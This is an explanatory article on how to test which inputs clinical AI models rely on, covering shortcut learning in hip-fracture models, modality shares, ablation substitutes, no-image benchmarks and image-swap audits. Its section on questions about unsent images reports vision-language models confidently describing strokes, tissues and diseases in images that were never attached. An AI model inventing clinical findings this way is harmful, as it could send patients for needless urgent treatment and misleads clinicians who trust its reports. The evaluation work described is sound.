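# Verifying which input a clinical AI model relies on: ablation, counterfactual tests and Shapley scores

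## What it means for a clinical AI to rely on an input

Clinical AI models estimate a diagnosis, a risk or the answer to a medical question from data about a patient. Many take several kinds of data, or *modalities*, at once, such as a scan, a written question, laboratory values and the patient's age. A trained model's *reliance* on an input is the degree to which its output depends on that input. Accuracy does not measure reliance, because a model can flag a fracture either from the broken bone in the image or from signs that the image came from a scanner used for most emergencies, and the two may be hard to tell apart on a test set.

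Hip radiographs supplied an early demonstration. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained an image model to detect fractures on 17,587 radiographs from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, 572 of them with a fracture. The model received the pixels and nothing else. On radiographs of other patients it reached an AUC of 0.78. (The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fracture case above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

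The team then used the same image features to predict 19 variables other than fracture, and every model beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the scan order was marked "priority". The features also predicted five patient variables: sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. Fifteen of the 19 variables were associated with fracture in the hospital's data. The fracture model could therefore get many cases right from the scanner and the patient's profile, without detecting the fracture itself.

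To find out whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 fracture images and paired each with a fracture-free image from a patient who was similar on the chosen variables. The matched variables then no longer separate the two groups, so any AUC above 0.5 has to come from something else in the image. The AUC was 0.77 with randomly picked comparison images, 0.76 after matching on age and sex, 0.67 after matching on all five patient variables, and 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) after matching on the hospital variables as well. These steps do not fully separate the effects of patient and hospital variables, because matching on symptoms also happened to even out the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners.

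The finding applies to that model, not to fracture detection in general. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and others, and its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching, though they had fewer variables to match on. Gale's group had trained on about twice as many images, with a higher fracture rate, and had cropped each film to the hip joint at high resolution. The New York model used whole films shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, with features that an existing network had learned from everyday photographs. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that 572 fractures may have been too few to learn from.

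Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on who uses the score. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a program working alone may as well use everything that predicts fracture. But a radiologist who already knows that the patient is 84 and fell yesterday will count those facts twice if the image score includes them without her knowing. They simulated this double counting by combining the image score with the patient variables as though the two were independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that learned from both together.

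Such a feature is called a *shortcut*: it predicts the label in the data but is not the clinical evidence the model should use. The New York model also shows why "relies on the image" is too vague, since the image was its only input and yet it hardly used the fracture.

### Models with more than one input

Most of these systems use other data as well as images. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020) give the clinical reason in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*. Physicians interpret scans more accurately when they also consider the patient's history and laboratory results. Developers combine scans and records in three main ways.

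- Early fusion joins the inputs, or features extracted from them, into one list before a single model processes them.
- Late fusion runs a separate model on each modality and combines their predictions, for instance by averaging two probabilities.
- Hybrid fusion (also called intermediate or joint fusion) lets the modalities interact inside the network, so that the weight of an image region can depend on the clinical history.

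*Multimodal fusion with deep neural networks for leveraging CT imaging* compares all three fusion designs on one task, detecting pulmonary embolism from a CT scan and the patient's record. The design affects how hard it is to establish which input a model relies on. In a late-fusion model that averages two probabilities, one from each input, anyone can look up what the CT model contributed. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* therefore rates late fusion as easier to audit, but says it misses finer interactions between the inputs. A hybrid model has no such intermediate number, so only an experiment can measure the CT scan's contribution.

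A *vision-language model* pairs a language model with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. It takes a scan and a question, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?", and answers in text. Developers usually report its accuracy on public radiology question sets such as VQA-RAD and SLAKE. According to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), accuracy on such sets overstates how much visual reasoning the models do.

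### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Two inputs may carry the same information. In the New York data, hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. When inputs overlap like this, a model can rely on either one or both and score about the same. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, consider all models whose error is close to the best and examine how much their reliance on one variable varies. The range can be large, and then a good score is almost no evidence of which of those models one has.

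In *What are you looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) trained several networks to classify chest disease from a radiograph and its written report, then masked parts of each input and recorded how far the output moved. The result is an *attribution*, a number or map that assigns parts of a model's output to its inputs. The proportion assigned to one modality is that modality's *share*. Two of the networks differed only in their image encoder. Their mean AUCs were 0.904 and 0.892, but the image's share was 2% in the first and 59% in the second. The shares depend somewhat on the size of the masked patches, as Gapp and colleagues acknowledge, but patch size is unlikely to explain so large a gap between networks masked in the same way.

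The network with the 2% share is a case of *unimodal collapse*, in which a multimodal model depends almost entirely on one modality. Another of their networks, built to predict relapse in head and neck cancer from CT and patient data, gave the scan a share of 0.00. Collapse and shortcuts are separate problems. The relapse model used clinical facts such as age, tumour virus status and treatment, which are proper evidence, but it did not use the scan. It ranked patients less well than a network with the same encoder that had only the scan.

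A model may also be able to guess the label from one input alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model on the text of a large chest-radiograph question set. Without ever receiving an image, it outscored every leading multimodal model on the held-out test questions and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), a *text-only control*, a language model that gets the question but no image, scored 55.3% and beat two multimodal systems.

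This happens partly because some questions don't require a picture. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, therefore had clinicians select 175 multiple-choice questions that do. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, so even on these questions it could get some information from the wording and answer options. On a larger set named after the journal JAMA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored just under 85% with images, but removing the images lowered Gemini's score by 9.9 points and o3's by only 2.1.

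High accuracy on text alone shows that the text is enough to answer many of the questions. A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one, as a physician who could guess the diagnosis from the history still looks at the film. The phrase "relies on" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean that the model needs an input to answer correctly or that it uses the input when available.

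### Turning "relies on" into a claim that a test can refute

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published explanation methods all work by removing inputs and watching the model, and that they differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the effect. For clinical models it helps to spell out four choices. (How to remove an input is a problem of its own.)

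A claim that a model relies on an input may concern a whole modality (the CT), one field of the record (creatinine) or a region of the image (the shadow in the left lower lobe). Evidence that the model relies on a large unit, such as a modality, does not show that it relies on a particular part of it. The hip-fracture model, for example, would have passed any test of reliance on the whole modality.

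Whether a model relies on an input can depend on which output is measured. Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient a 0.81 probability of sepsis with the lactate value and 0.66 without it, and the alarm sounds at 0.60. Removing lactate changes the probability but not whether the alarm sounds, so accuracy on this patient is also unchanged. Reports that lactate "had no effect" and that it "raised the risk by 15 points" can therefore both be true of the same run.

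A claim about reliance can describe one case, such as "The photograph decided this patient's melanoma warning", or a population, such as "Across 5,000 patients, removing the photograph lowers accuracy by four points". The population average can hide large differences between patients. For example, a model might use the photograph only for the few patients with no written history, but depend on it completely for them.

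An input is *necessary* if removing it while keeping the others changes the output. It is *sufficient* if it produces the output without the others. It is merely *influential* if it changes the output in some combinations of inputs. For example, an imaginary alarm for pulmonary embolism uses a CT scan and a D-dimer blood test, and treats a missing input as negative. For a patient in whom both are positive, the *value function* v(S) gives the alarm's output when only the inputs in the set S are present, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for none.

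| Rule inside the model | v(CT) | v(D-dimer) | v(both) | Effect of removing CT: v(both) − v(D-dimer) | Effect of CT alone: v(CT) − v(neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either is positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm only if both are positive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the "either" rule, the CT is sufficient but not necessary, so an auditor who only removes inputs one at a time will conclude that neither input matters. An auditor who only supplies inputs one at a time will reach the same wrong conclusion under the "both" rule, where the CT is necessary but not sufficient. The CT's Shapley value, which averages its effect over every order in which the inputs can be added, is one half under each rule. The second row is also the clearest example of an *interaction*, a part of the output that depends on inputs jointly.

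Fisher and colleagues' definition of "model reliance" shows what a fully specified claim looks like. For a fixed model *f* and an input X, they compare two average losses, where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions:

MR(*f*) = e_switch(*f*) / e_orig(*f*)

Reliance on an input X can be measured as the model's average loss with X scrambled, divided by its average loss on intact data. To scramble X, each patient's value is replaced with that of another patient drawn at random, while the true label and all other inputs stay the same. X may be one field or a group of fields. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling X doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the loss is unchanged. The ratio tests whether the model needs X to maintain its average loss across the population. A ratio of 1 does not prove that the model ignores X, because individual predictions may get better for some patients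 and worse for others, leaving the average unchanged.

Reliance is defined for a fixed model. If a new model trained without the scan is just as accurate, the other inputs can replace the scan, but the model already installed in the hospital may still depend on it. The comparison of hospital variables with and without the image was an experiment of this kind, so its result describes the data.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

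Many systems explain their own output with a heat map over the scan or a paragraph of reasoning, but such an explanation may not show which inputs the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. In a clinic, a plausible explanation is one that agrees with what a clinician expects. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applies this warning to clinical decision support, where a doctor who accepts such an explanation may treat the patient wrongly, and adds that researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness.

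An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model received no radiographs, yet its explanations of chest radiographs were in some cases indistinguishable from the reference explanations. They were plausible but could not have been faithful, at least as descriptions of an image. A heat map for the New York fracture model that highlighted the scanner's markings at the edge of the film might be entirely faithful, but a radiologist would probably dismiss the heat map as broken when the fault was in the model. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* likewise cautions against treating attention maps, which display the internal weights a network gives to parts of its input, as causal explanations on their own.

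In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tried to measure how often a model describes an image without relying on it for its answer. They tested three versions of one vision-language model on 400 medical questions, each asked once with its own image and once with an image from another question. In 38 to 43% of cases, depending on the version, the model described something visual but gave the same answer for both images. This is an upper estimate, because the same answer will sometimes be correct for both.

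### Scores that need the right answer and scores that do not

Anyone reading an audit should check whether its measure of reliance requires correct labels. Zafar and colleagues' Visual Reliance Score requires them because it is the accuracy with the right image minus the accuracy with the wrong one. Their Image Sensitivity is the proportion of answers that change when the image changes, so it can be calculated without labels. Gapp and colleagues' shares don't require labels either, but Fisher's ratio does.

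The two scores can change in opposite directions after the same training. On the 100 questions from VQA-RAD, the original model had a label-based Visual Reliance Score of 0.09 and an Image Sensitivity of 43%. Further training on medical images with text raised the Visual Reliance Score to 0.17, which implies more reliance on the image, but lowered Image Sensitivity to 29%, which implies less. A version trained further on text alone reached the same accuracy as the image-trained one, 63%, with a Visual Reliance Score of 0.14 and an Image Sensitivity of 42%.

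The Visual Reliance Score can rise while Image Sensitivity falls because they are calculated differently. The first is the share of questions that the right image turns from wrong to correct, minus the share that it turns from correct to wrong. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect it, whereas Image Sensitivity counts every change equally. Zafar and colleagues attribute the rise in the Visual Reliance Score to better text shortcuts. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the text was identical in both conditions, so an answer based on the text alone would have been the same in both and added nothing to the difference. The scores fit a model that changed its answer less often but with a larger net gain in correct answers. The rise from 0.09 to 0.17 is small, however, amounting to eight questions.

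In a hospital, the choice between scores that need labels and scores that don't is partly practical, because confirmed diagnoses arrive late or never. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for labelled data as a drawback of earlier scores for interaction between modalities. Hospitals can compute a label-free score before diagnoses are confirmed. But the score can't distinguish a model that responds to a fracture from one that responds to the make of the scanner, which requires labels for both the fracture and the scanner.

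## Removing an input and measuring what changes

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on an input is to remove it and measure how the output changes. Researchers call this *ablation*, but they use the word for two procedures. Some train a new model without the input and compare its accuracy with the original's. Others keep the trained model and withhold the input, or replace it with something uninformative, when the model makes its prediction. Retraining measures how much a model benefits from learning from the input, but finding out what an existing model uses requires testing that model.

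### Retraining without the input

In *Multitask learning for early treatment response and survival prediction in lung cancer*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) predicted which lung tumours would respond to radiotherapy, using data from 142 patients at one hospital. They used three inputs: measurements from the planning CT, the radiation dose in the tumour, and measurements from the first cone-beam CT, a low-contrast scan that the treatment machine takes to position the patient. They evaluated each set of inputs by five-fold cross-validation, training a new network on four fifths of the patients, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been tested.

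| Inputs | AUC (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| CT | 0.788 ± 0.095 |
| CT and dose | 0.812 ± 0.088 |
| CT, dose and first cone-beam CT | 0.838 ± 0.084 |

The gains in average AUC, 0.024 and 0.026, are small relative to the standard deviations of near 0.09, so they don't establish that each input adds something. Each test fold held about 28 patients, about eight of them non-responders, so one badly ranked non-responder can lower a fold's AUC by as much as 0.125. All the networks used the same folds, so the differences between networks may vary less than the scores do, but Li and colleagues report only the averages and standard deviations.

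Their final model reached 0.858 with the same three inputs, but it also predicted survival and response jointly and weighted the inputs separately for each patient. They measure the benefit of the first cone-beam scan by comparing 0.858 with the 0.812 for CT and dose, which may credit the scan with improvements that came from the model's design.

Even with 10,000 patients, the table could not show which inputs the final network uses, because each row describes a different network. The network with all three inputs might not use the CT if the cone-beam scan carries the same information. Li and colleagues also added the inputs in only one order, so they had no network without the CT for comparison.

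The same study also shows that how much a model relies on an input can differ greatly from how much that input helps it. When the researchers added a second, a third and then all later cone-beam scans, the AUC fell to 0.831, 0.798 and 0.762, which is lower than with the planning CT alone. The extra scans can't have made the patients' data less informative. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had too many features for so few patients. If so, it probably relied a good deal on the later scans, and this made its predictions worse. Removing those scans from the trained network might change its predictions considerably, even though the network performed better when it was trained without them.

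### Masking a fixed model's inputs piece by piece

Gapp and colleagues obtained the image shares of 2% and 59% quoted earlier with an attribution method that works on the finished model. The method is a form of *occlusion*, which means ablating one part of an input at a time.

1. Run the model on a patient's complete data and record its outputs, one number for each disease.
2. Mask one part of one modality. In an image this is a patch, which they fill with the image's own mean pixel value. In a report it is a single word. In a table it is one field, which they replace with a mean from the whole dataset.
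3. Run the model again and record how far each output moved, ignoring the direction.
4. Restore that part, mask the next one, and continue through the whole modality, adding up the movements.
5. Average the total over all patients, repeat for the other modalities, and divide each modality's total by the sum of them all.

In symbols, let p₀ be the output for disease *c* and patient *k* on complete data, and p(*i*, *l*) the same output after masking part *l* of modality *i*. With N patients,

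D(*i*) = (1/N) Σₖ Σₗ Σ꜀ | p₀ − p(*i*, *l*) |

m(*i*) = D(*i*) / (D(1) + D(2) + … + D(*n*))

where m(*i*) is the share of modality *i* among *n* modalities. Suppose that masking the patches of one film moves a single output by 0.12 in total, and masking the words of its report moves it by 0.28. The image's share is then 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

Gapp and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. The first was to detect 14 kinds of finding from a chest radiograph and its report, with the names of the findings deleted from the text (377 test patients). The second was to detect eye disease from a retinal photograph and seven facts about the patient, such as age and years with diabetes (3,254 test images). The third was to predict relapse in head and neck cancer from CT and nine clinical facts (89 test patients). They also trained networks on one modality alone, so we can compare the two kinds of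 ablation. In the table, ResNet and ViT are image encoders, Llama 2 is a language model, and MLP is a simple network for text or tabular data. The scores are AUCs for the two detection tasks and concordance indices for the relapse task. Both run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Task | Network | Image's share | Score, both inputs | Score, image only | Score, text or table only |
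|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | ViT + Llama 2 | 13% | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Chest | ResNet + Llama 2 | 18% | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Chest | ViT + MLP | 2% | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Chest | ResNet + MLP | 59% | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Retina | ResNet + MLP | 92% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Retina | ViT + MLP | 67% | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Relapse | ResNet + MLP | 65% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
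| Relapse | ViT + MLP | 0% | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

In the fourth row, a network trained on the report alone scored 0.921, and one trained on the report and the film scored 0.892, so by the retraining test the film did not help. Yet masking the film accounted for 59% of the change in the second network's output. The film influenced that network heavily without improving it, which is a reason not to read a share as a measure of usefulness. Gapp and colleagues observe that modalities with larger shares tend to do better alone, and suggest that the shares may partly reflect this, but the fourth row is an exception.

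Both of the collapses mentioned earlier occurred in networks that pair a ViT with an MLP. Gapp and colleagues also describe the retinal photograph's 92% share as a tendency to collapse. That case looks less worrying because the photograph alone scored 0.899 and the patient's details only 0.669, and it can be right for a model to rely mostly on the more informative input.

Masks that are too small can understate the image's share. If a model can recognise an opacity from any of several patches, masking them one at a time will barely change its output, as with the "either is positive" alarm in the embolism example. The chest films were divided into 196 patches, but the CT was divided into only eight blocks, each half as wide, high and deep as the scan, because smaller blocks hid too little of the tumour. Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no separate term for interactions.

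Combining the changes in all 14 outputs can also hide which input mattered most for one of them. One patient had a catheter, and the model correctly reported a support device. The patch with the most effect on that output had the lowest average effect across all 14. In the report, the word "catheter" likewise had the strongest effect on the support-device output but the weakest average effect, while "no" and "acute" had the strongest average effect. An auditor who wants to know why the model reported a device should measure changes in that output alone.

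### What to put in the input's place

Most networks can't accept an empty slot, so something has to fill it. Each *substitute input* has a fault of its own.

| Substitute | Fault |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Zero may be a real value. In the relapse data, 0 for papillomavirus status means "negative", so zeroing the field asserts a test result. |
| Average value | An average laboratory result describes an unremarkable patient and may count as evidence of health. The average of a yes/no field is a value that no patient has. |
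| Blank image | The model still receives a picture, and may treat it as a scan with no findings. |
| Noise | It destroys the anatomy but adds strong textures of its own, to which an image encoder may respond unpredictably. |
| Shuffled patches | Brightness, colour and texture survive, and so does any finding smaller than a patch. |
| Another patient's value | It is realistic alone but may form an impossible pair with the rest of the record. It also brings evidence about the other patient. |
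| Absent token (the image's place in the prompt is left out) | The model may refuse to answer or change how it answers. Many networks with fixed inputs don't allow it. |

The most serious fault, shared by nearly all these replacements, is that the model may never have seen such an input in training, so nothing determined what it should output for a grey square or a scrambled chest image. When the output changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar replacement, and the size of the change doesn't show which. Gapp and colleagues call this problem domain shift. To reduce it, they fill image patches with that image's own mean. For yes/no fields, they recommend using two digits, (1, 0) or (0, 1), so that (0, 0) can stand for "masked". This avoids asserting a false value, but (0, 0) is just as unfamiliar to a model that was not trained on it.

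Developers can prevent the problem by withholding inputs at random during training, so that the model learns what a missing scan looks like. An auditor who receives a finished model can rarely do this and has to try several substitutes for the removed input instead. Lotfinia and colleagues used noise, unrelated photographs and other patients' films in their chest-radiograph audit. Shapley values require the same choice, because calculating them also takes an output for every incomplete set of inputs.

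### One comparison with two answers

The choice of substitute for the removed input can determine the result. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* reports the accuracy of four versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical question sets. One is the base model. Two were trained further on about 23,000 medical questions, one without images and the other with them, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The fourth is the researchers' own model, CORAL, which also earned a reward whenever its answer changed after they replaced the image with a look-alike that had a different label.

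The researchers asked each model the questions with the real image, a uniform grey image, an image with its patches shuffled, no image, a look-alike image, and the real image damaged by noise, blur, compression or masking. The table gives accuracy for the first four conditions, and its last two columns show the drop in accuracy compared with the real image.

| Model | Real | Grey | Shuffled | None | Fall, no image | Fall, grey image |
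|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.565 | 0.435 | 0.438 | 0.345 | 0.220 | 0.130 |
| Text-trained | 0.563 | 0.448 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Image-trained | 0.588 | 0.463 | 0.488 | 0.548 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| CORAL | 0.633 | 0.510 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.125 | 0.123 |

The result depends on how the image is removed. Without an image, the base model gave 88 fewer correct answers and the image-trained model 16 fewer. With a grey image instead, they gave 52 and 50 fewer. An auditor who ran only the first test would conclude that the base model relies on images over five times as much as the image-trained model.

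A grey image provides no more evidence than no image, so a model that reacted only to the loss of evidence would score the same with both. The base model did nine points worse with no image than with a grey one, while the image-trained model did 8.5 points better with no image. If most of the questions outside the four-option set PMC-VQA are yes/no questions, as they are in the VQA-RAD set, guessing would get about 44% right overall. The base model's 34.5% is well below that, which suggests that it sometimes refused to answer or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The image-trained model may have learned to answer regardless, but confirming this explanation would require the raw answers.

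All four models did better with the real image than with either substitute, but their ranking depended on which substitute was used. The paper takes the image-trained model's high score without an image as a sign that the model does not rely on visual input. It also says this model did worst on real images, but its figures show that the model's score on real images, 0.588, was its best.

The paper builds several metrics from these conditions.

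- The *Visual Reliance Score* is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the shuffled one. Zafar and colleagues used the same name for a score based on another question's image, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.
- *Blank Drop* is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the grey one.
- The *Visual Hallucination Rate* is the proportion of questions that the model gets wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one.

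The last name overstates what the metric measures. The metric counts the questions on which the real image seems to have made the model's answer worse, but nobody checks whether the model described something that wasn't there. Such cases can also occur by chance, and a model that flipped a coin for every yes/no question would score 0.25.

CORAL lowered the Visual Hallucination Rate from the base model's 0.140 to 0.060, a fall of 8 points (95% confidence interval 4.25 to 11.75). Its Visual Reliance Score rose from 0.128 to 0.165, but the interval for that change includes zero. The Visual Reliance Score is the share of questions where the real image corrected the answer, minus the share where it did harm, which is the Visual Hallucination Rate. Adding the two metrics gives the share of corrected answers, about 0.268 for the base model and 0.225 for CORAL. CORAL's higher score therefore came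 entirely from fewer harmful changes, since helpful ones also became rarer.

The paper's Image Sensitivity result is consistent with this. The metric is the proportion of answers that stay the same after shuffling, the reverse of Zafar and colleagues' definition, so a lower value is better. CORAL kept its answer on 70% of the questions and the base model on 52%, although CORAL's training had rewarded it for changing. The researchers report this as an unfavourable result and show that it could easily have gone unnoticed. When they compared the complete output text instead of the extracted answer, the base model's text matched in only 0.3% of cases, which would have made the model appear extremely sensitive to the image. The text rarely matched because the model writes out long reasoning whose wording is almost never identical.

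The paper defines the Visual Benefit Rate as the proportion of questions that a model answers correctly with the image and wrongly without it. But for all four models, the published rate equals accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. That would be true only if no model ever got a question right without the image and wrong with it, which is hard to believe when shuffled images produced such reversals on 6 to 17% of questions. The published column probably contains the net difference, and it needs a correction or at least an explanation.

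The researchers also note that 100 questions per set are enough to establish that CORAL improves accuracy and the Visual Hallucination Rate, but not to establish its effect on the other metrics. They add that CORAL trained on material from some of the question sets used to test it, and that all the models belong to one family.

In a larger run, without CORAL, replacing the image with its nearest look-alike lowered the models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The smaller medical drop may not mean that the models rely less on the image, because two chest films may resemble each other more closely than two holiday photographs. A look-alike must also have a different label, but that label seems to be the answer to the other image's own question. If so, the swap needn't change the correct answer to the original question.

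### Scores below chance

Removing a model's images can push its accuracy below chance, though in principle it should fall no further than chance. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested five small vision-language models on 2,000 four-option questions from PMC-VQA, where guessing would score 25%. Without images, three models scored between 32% and 37%, while InternVL2-2B fell from 31.7% to 21.9% and SmolVLM2-2.2B fell from 41.5% to 21.9%.

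Neither model could have refused, because the scoring program took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated highest. Both models probably answered A every time, perhaps because the prompt gave A as its example of a properly formatted answer. A is correct for 437 of the 2,000 questions, so always choosing it would have scored 21.9%. Ma and colleagues say that both models defaulted to the most frequent answer position, but by their own counts that is B, which is correct for 638 questions and would have scored 31.9%.

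The fall in accuracy depends partly on which answer a model settles on without the image. If SmolVLM2 had settled on B, its accuracy would have fallen by 9.6 points instead of 19.6, and InternVL2's would have risen by 0.2 points, even though the image was missing either way. An auditor should therefore check the distribution of answers in the no-image run and compare the model's score with the scores from always choosing each option and from random guessing.

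A model can also score below chance by declining to answer. On the 175 questions that require the picture, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 3.4% without it, against 20% for guessing, because it often refused. A clinician would prefer that result to GPT-5's 38%. On the full set of questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-4o also had the largest fall in accuracy of the six models tested, from 66.9% to 37.3%, while GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. If refusals caused much of GPT-4o's fall, the fall reflects how often it declined to answer as well as how much it relied on the images. On the JAMA questions, its accuracy fell by one point, the smallest fall of the six. A no-image test should therefore report the proportion of questions that the model declined, its accuracy on the rest, and its overall accuracy.

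Gu and colleagues also tested why GPT-5 could still answer some questions without the images. When they reordered the answer options, its score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a loss of ten questions. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, it fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. With the images, the same replacement raised the score from 66.3% to 90.9%, since the irrelevant options were easy to rule out from the image. The questions and correct answers had not changed, so without the images GPT-5 must have been using the original wrong options, possibly because the questions were in its training data. Anyone running a no-image test on multiple-choice questions should at least shuffle the options.

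### Questions about an image that nobody sent

In a hospital, a model may not receive an image because an upload fails or a program drops an attachment. Asadi and colleagues tested how leading models of late 2025 respond when this happens. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image and no mention that one was missing. Their *mirage rate* is the proportion of replies that neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty. It averaged more than 60% across the models. When they added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90 to 100% for most models. GPT-5 judged the replies and was also one of the models tested, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

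The models gave specific answers even though no image was attached. Asked about a brain MRI, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. To see which diagnoses came up most, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, in a prompt that falsely stated that one image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them, and the frequent ones included heart attack and melanoma. If an image fails to upload, the model could therefore report a disease that sends the patient for urgent treatment.

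The models detected a missing image more often in their consumer chat applications than through the programming interface that hospital software would use. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed the difference. A hospital should therefore run this test on its own installation, with the exact text its software adds to each request.

Asadi and colleagues also define a *mirage score*, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. The figure of 70 to 80% quoted earlier is an average of these scores. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that is 70% accurate with images and guesses at random without them gets a mirage score of 71%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 43.9% without, which gives a mirage score of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting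 that from both accuracies lowers the mirage score to about 52%. The model still gets a lot right from text alone, but the result is weaker than the published ratio suggests.

The way the image is withheld also affects the score. Benchmark designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess, then discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess, so the usual control underestimates how much a model can get from the text. They hypothesize that the model answers in two different modes. Only the guessing prompt asked for a written reason, however, so the two runs differed in more than whether the model was told the image was missing.

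B-Clean, a proposed procedure for comparing models, silently withholds the images, removes every question that any of the models still answers correctly, and tests the models on the rest. With three models, it removed between 74 and 77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. Not all the removed questions were flawed, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be correct on 49% of questions.

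The remainder is also a biased sample, because it contains only questions that every model got wrong or left unanswered when given just the text. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on all questions to 15.4% on the remainder, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating these accuracies as absolute values or comparing them with those of models that were not used in the filtering.

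## Swapping one patient's image or text for another's

In a *swap*, the auditor replaces one patient's radiograph with another's. This avoids the main fault of grey squares and noise, because a model trained on radiographs has learned how to respond to them. A swap is a *counterfactual test*, in which the auditor changes one input, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the output changes as it should.

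Whether the output should change after a swap depends on the new patient. If the question is "Is there a pneumothorax?" and the original patient has one, the answer should stay Yes for another patient with a pneumothorax and become No for a patient without one. Zafar and colleagues didn't control whether the correct answer changed in the swaps described earlier.

The test also needs swaps between images with the same label. If every swap used an image with the opposite label, a model that answered by coin toss would change half of its answers, and so might a model that read the images moderately well. In same-label swaps, the coin-toss model would still change half of its answers, while the other model would change fewer.

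### An audit built on both swaps

Lotfinia and colleagues ran both swaps on eight systems that anyone can download. Five take a radiograph and a question. Three of these are general-purpose models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B) and two are medical models (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). Two text-only controls, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question. The eighth system, a vision-only reference, received only the radiograph. It consists of the image encoder RAD-DINO with a simple classifier on top for each finding.

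The 2,548 yes-or-no questions concern chest radiographs from the public MIMIC-CXR collection and fall into three blocks.

- 452 questions ask about a finding that a radiologist has marked with a box. The finding is always present.
- 1,400 questions ask about 13 findings, each present in 50 films and absent from 50, or ask whether any acute abnormality is present in one of 100 normal films.
- 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the film. In 576 of them the sentence contains an error.

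The researchers scored the swaps on the first two blocks, which hold 1,852 questions. For each system, they calculated three figures from the questions it had answered correctly with the original film.

- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage of those answers that stay the same when another patient's film with the same label replaces the original.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage that change when the new film has the opposite label.
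- The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), the extra changes that occur when the label changes.

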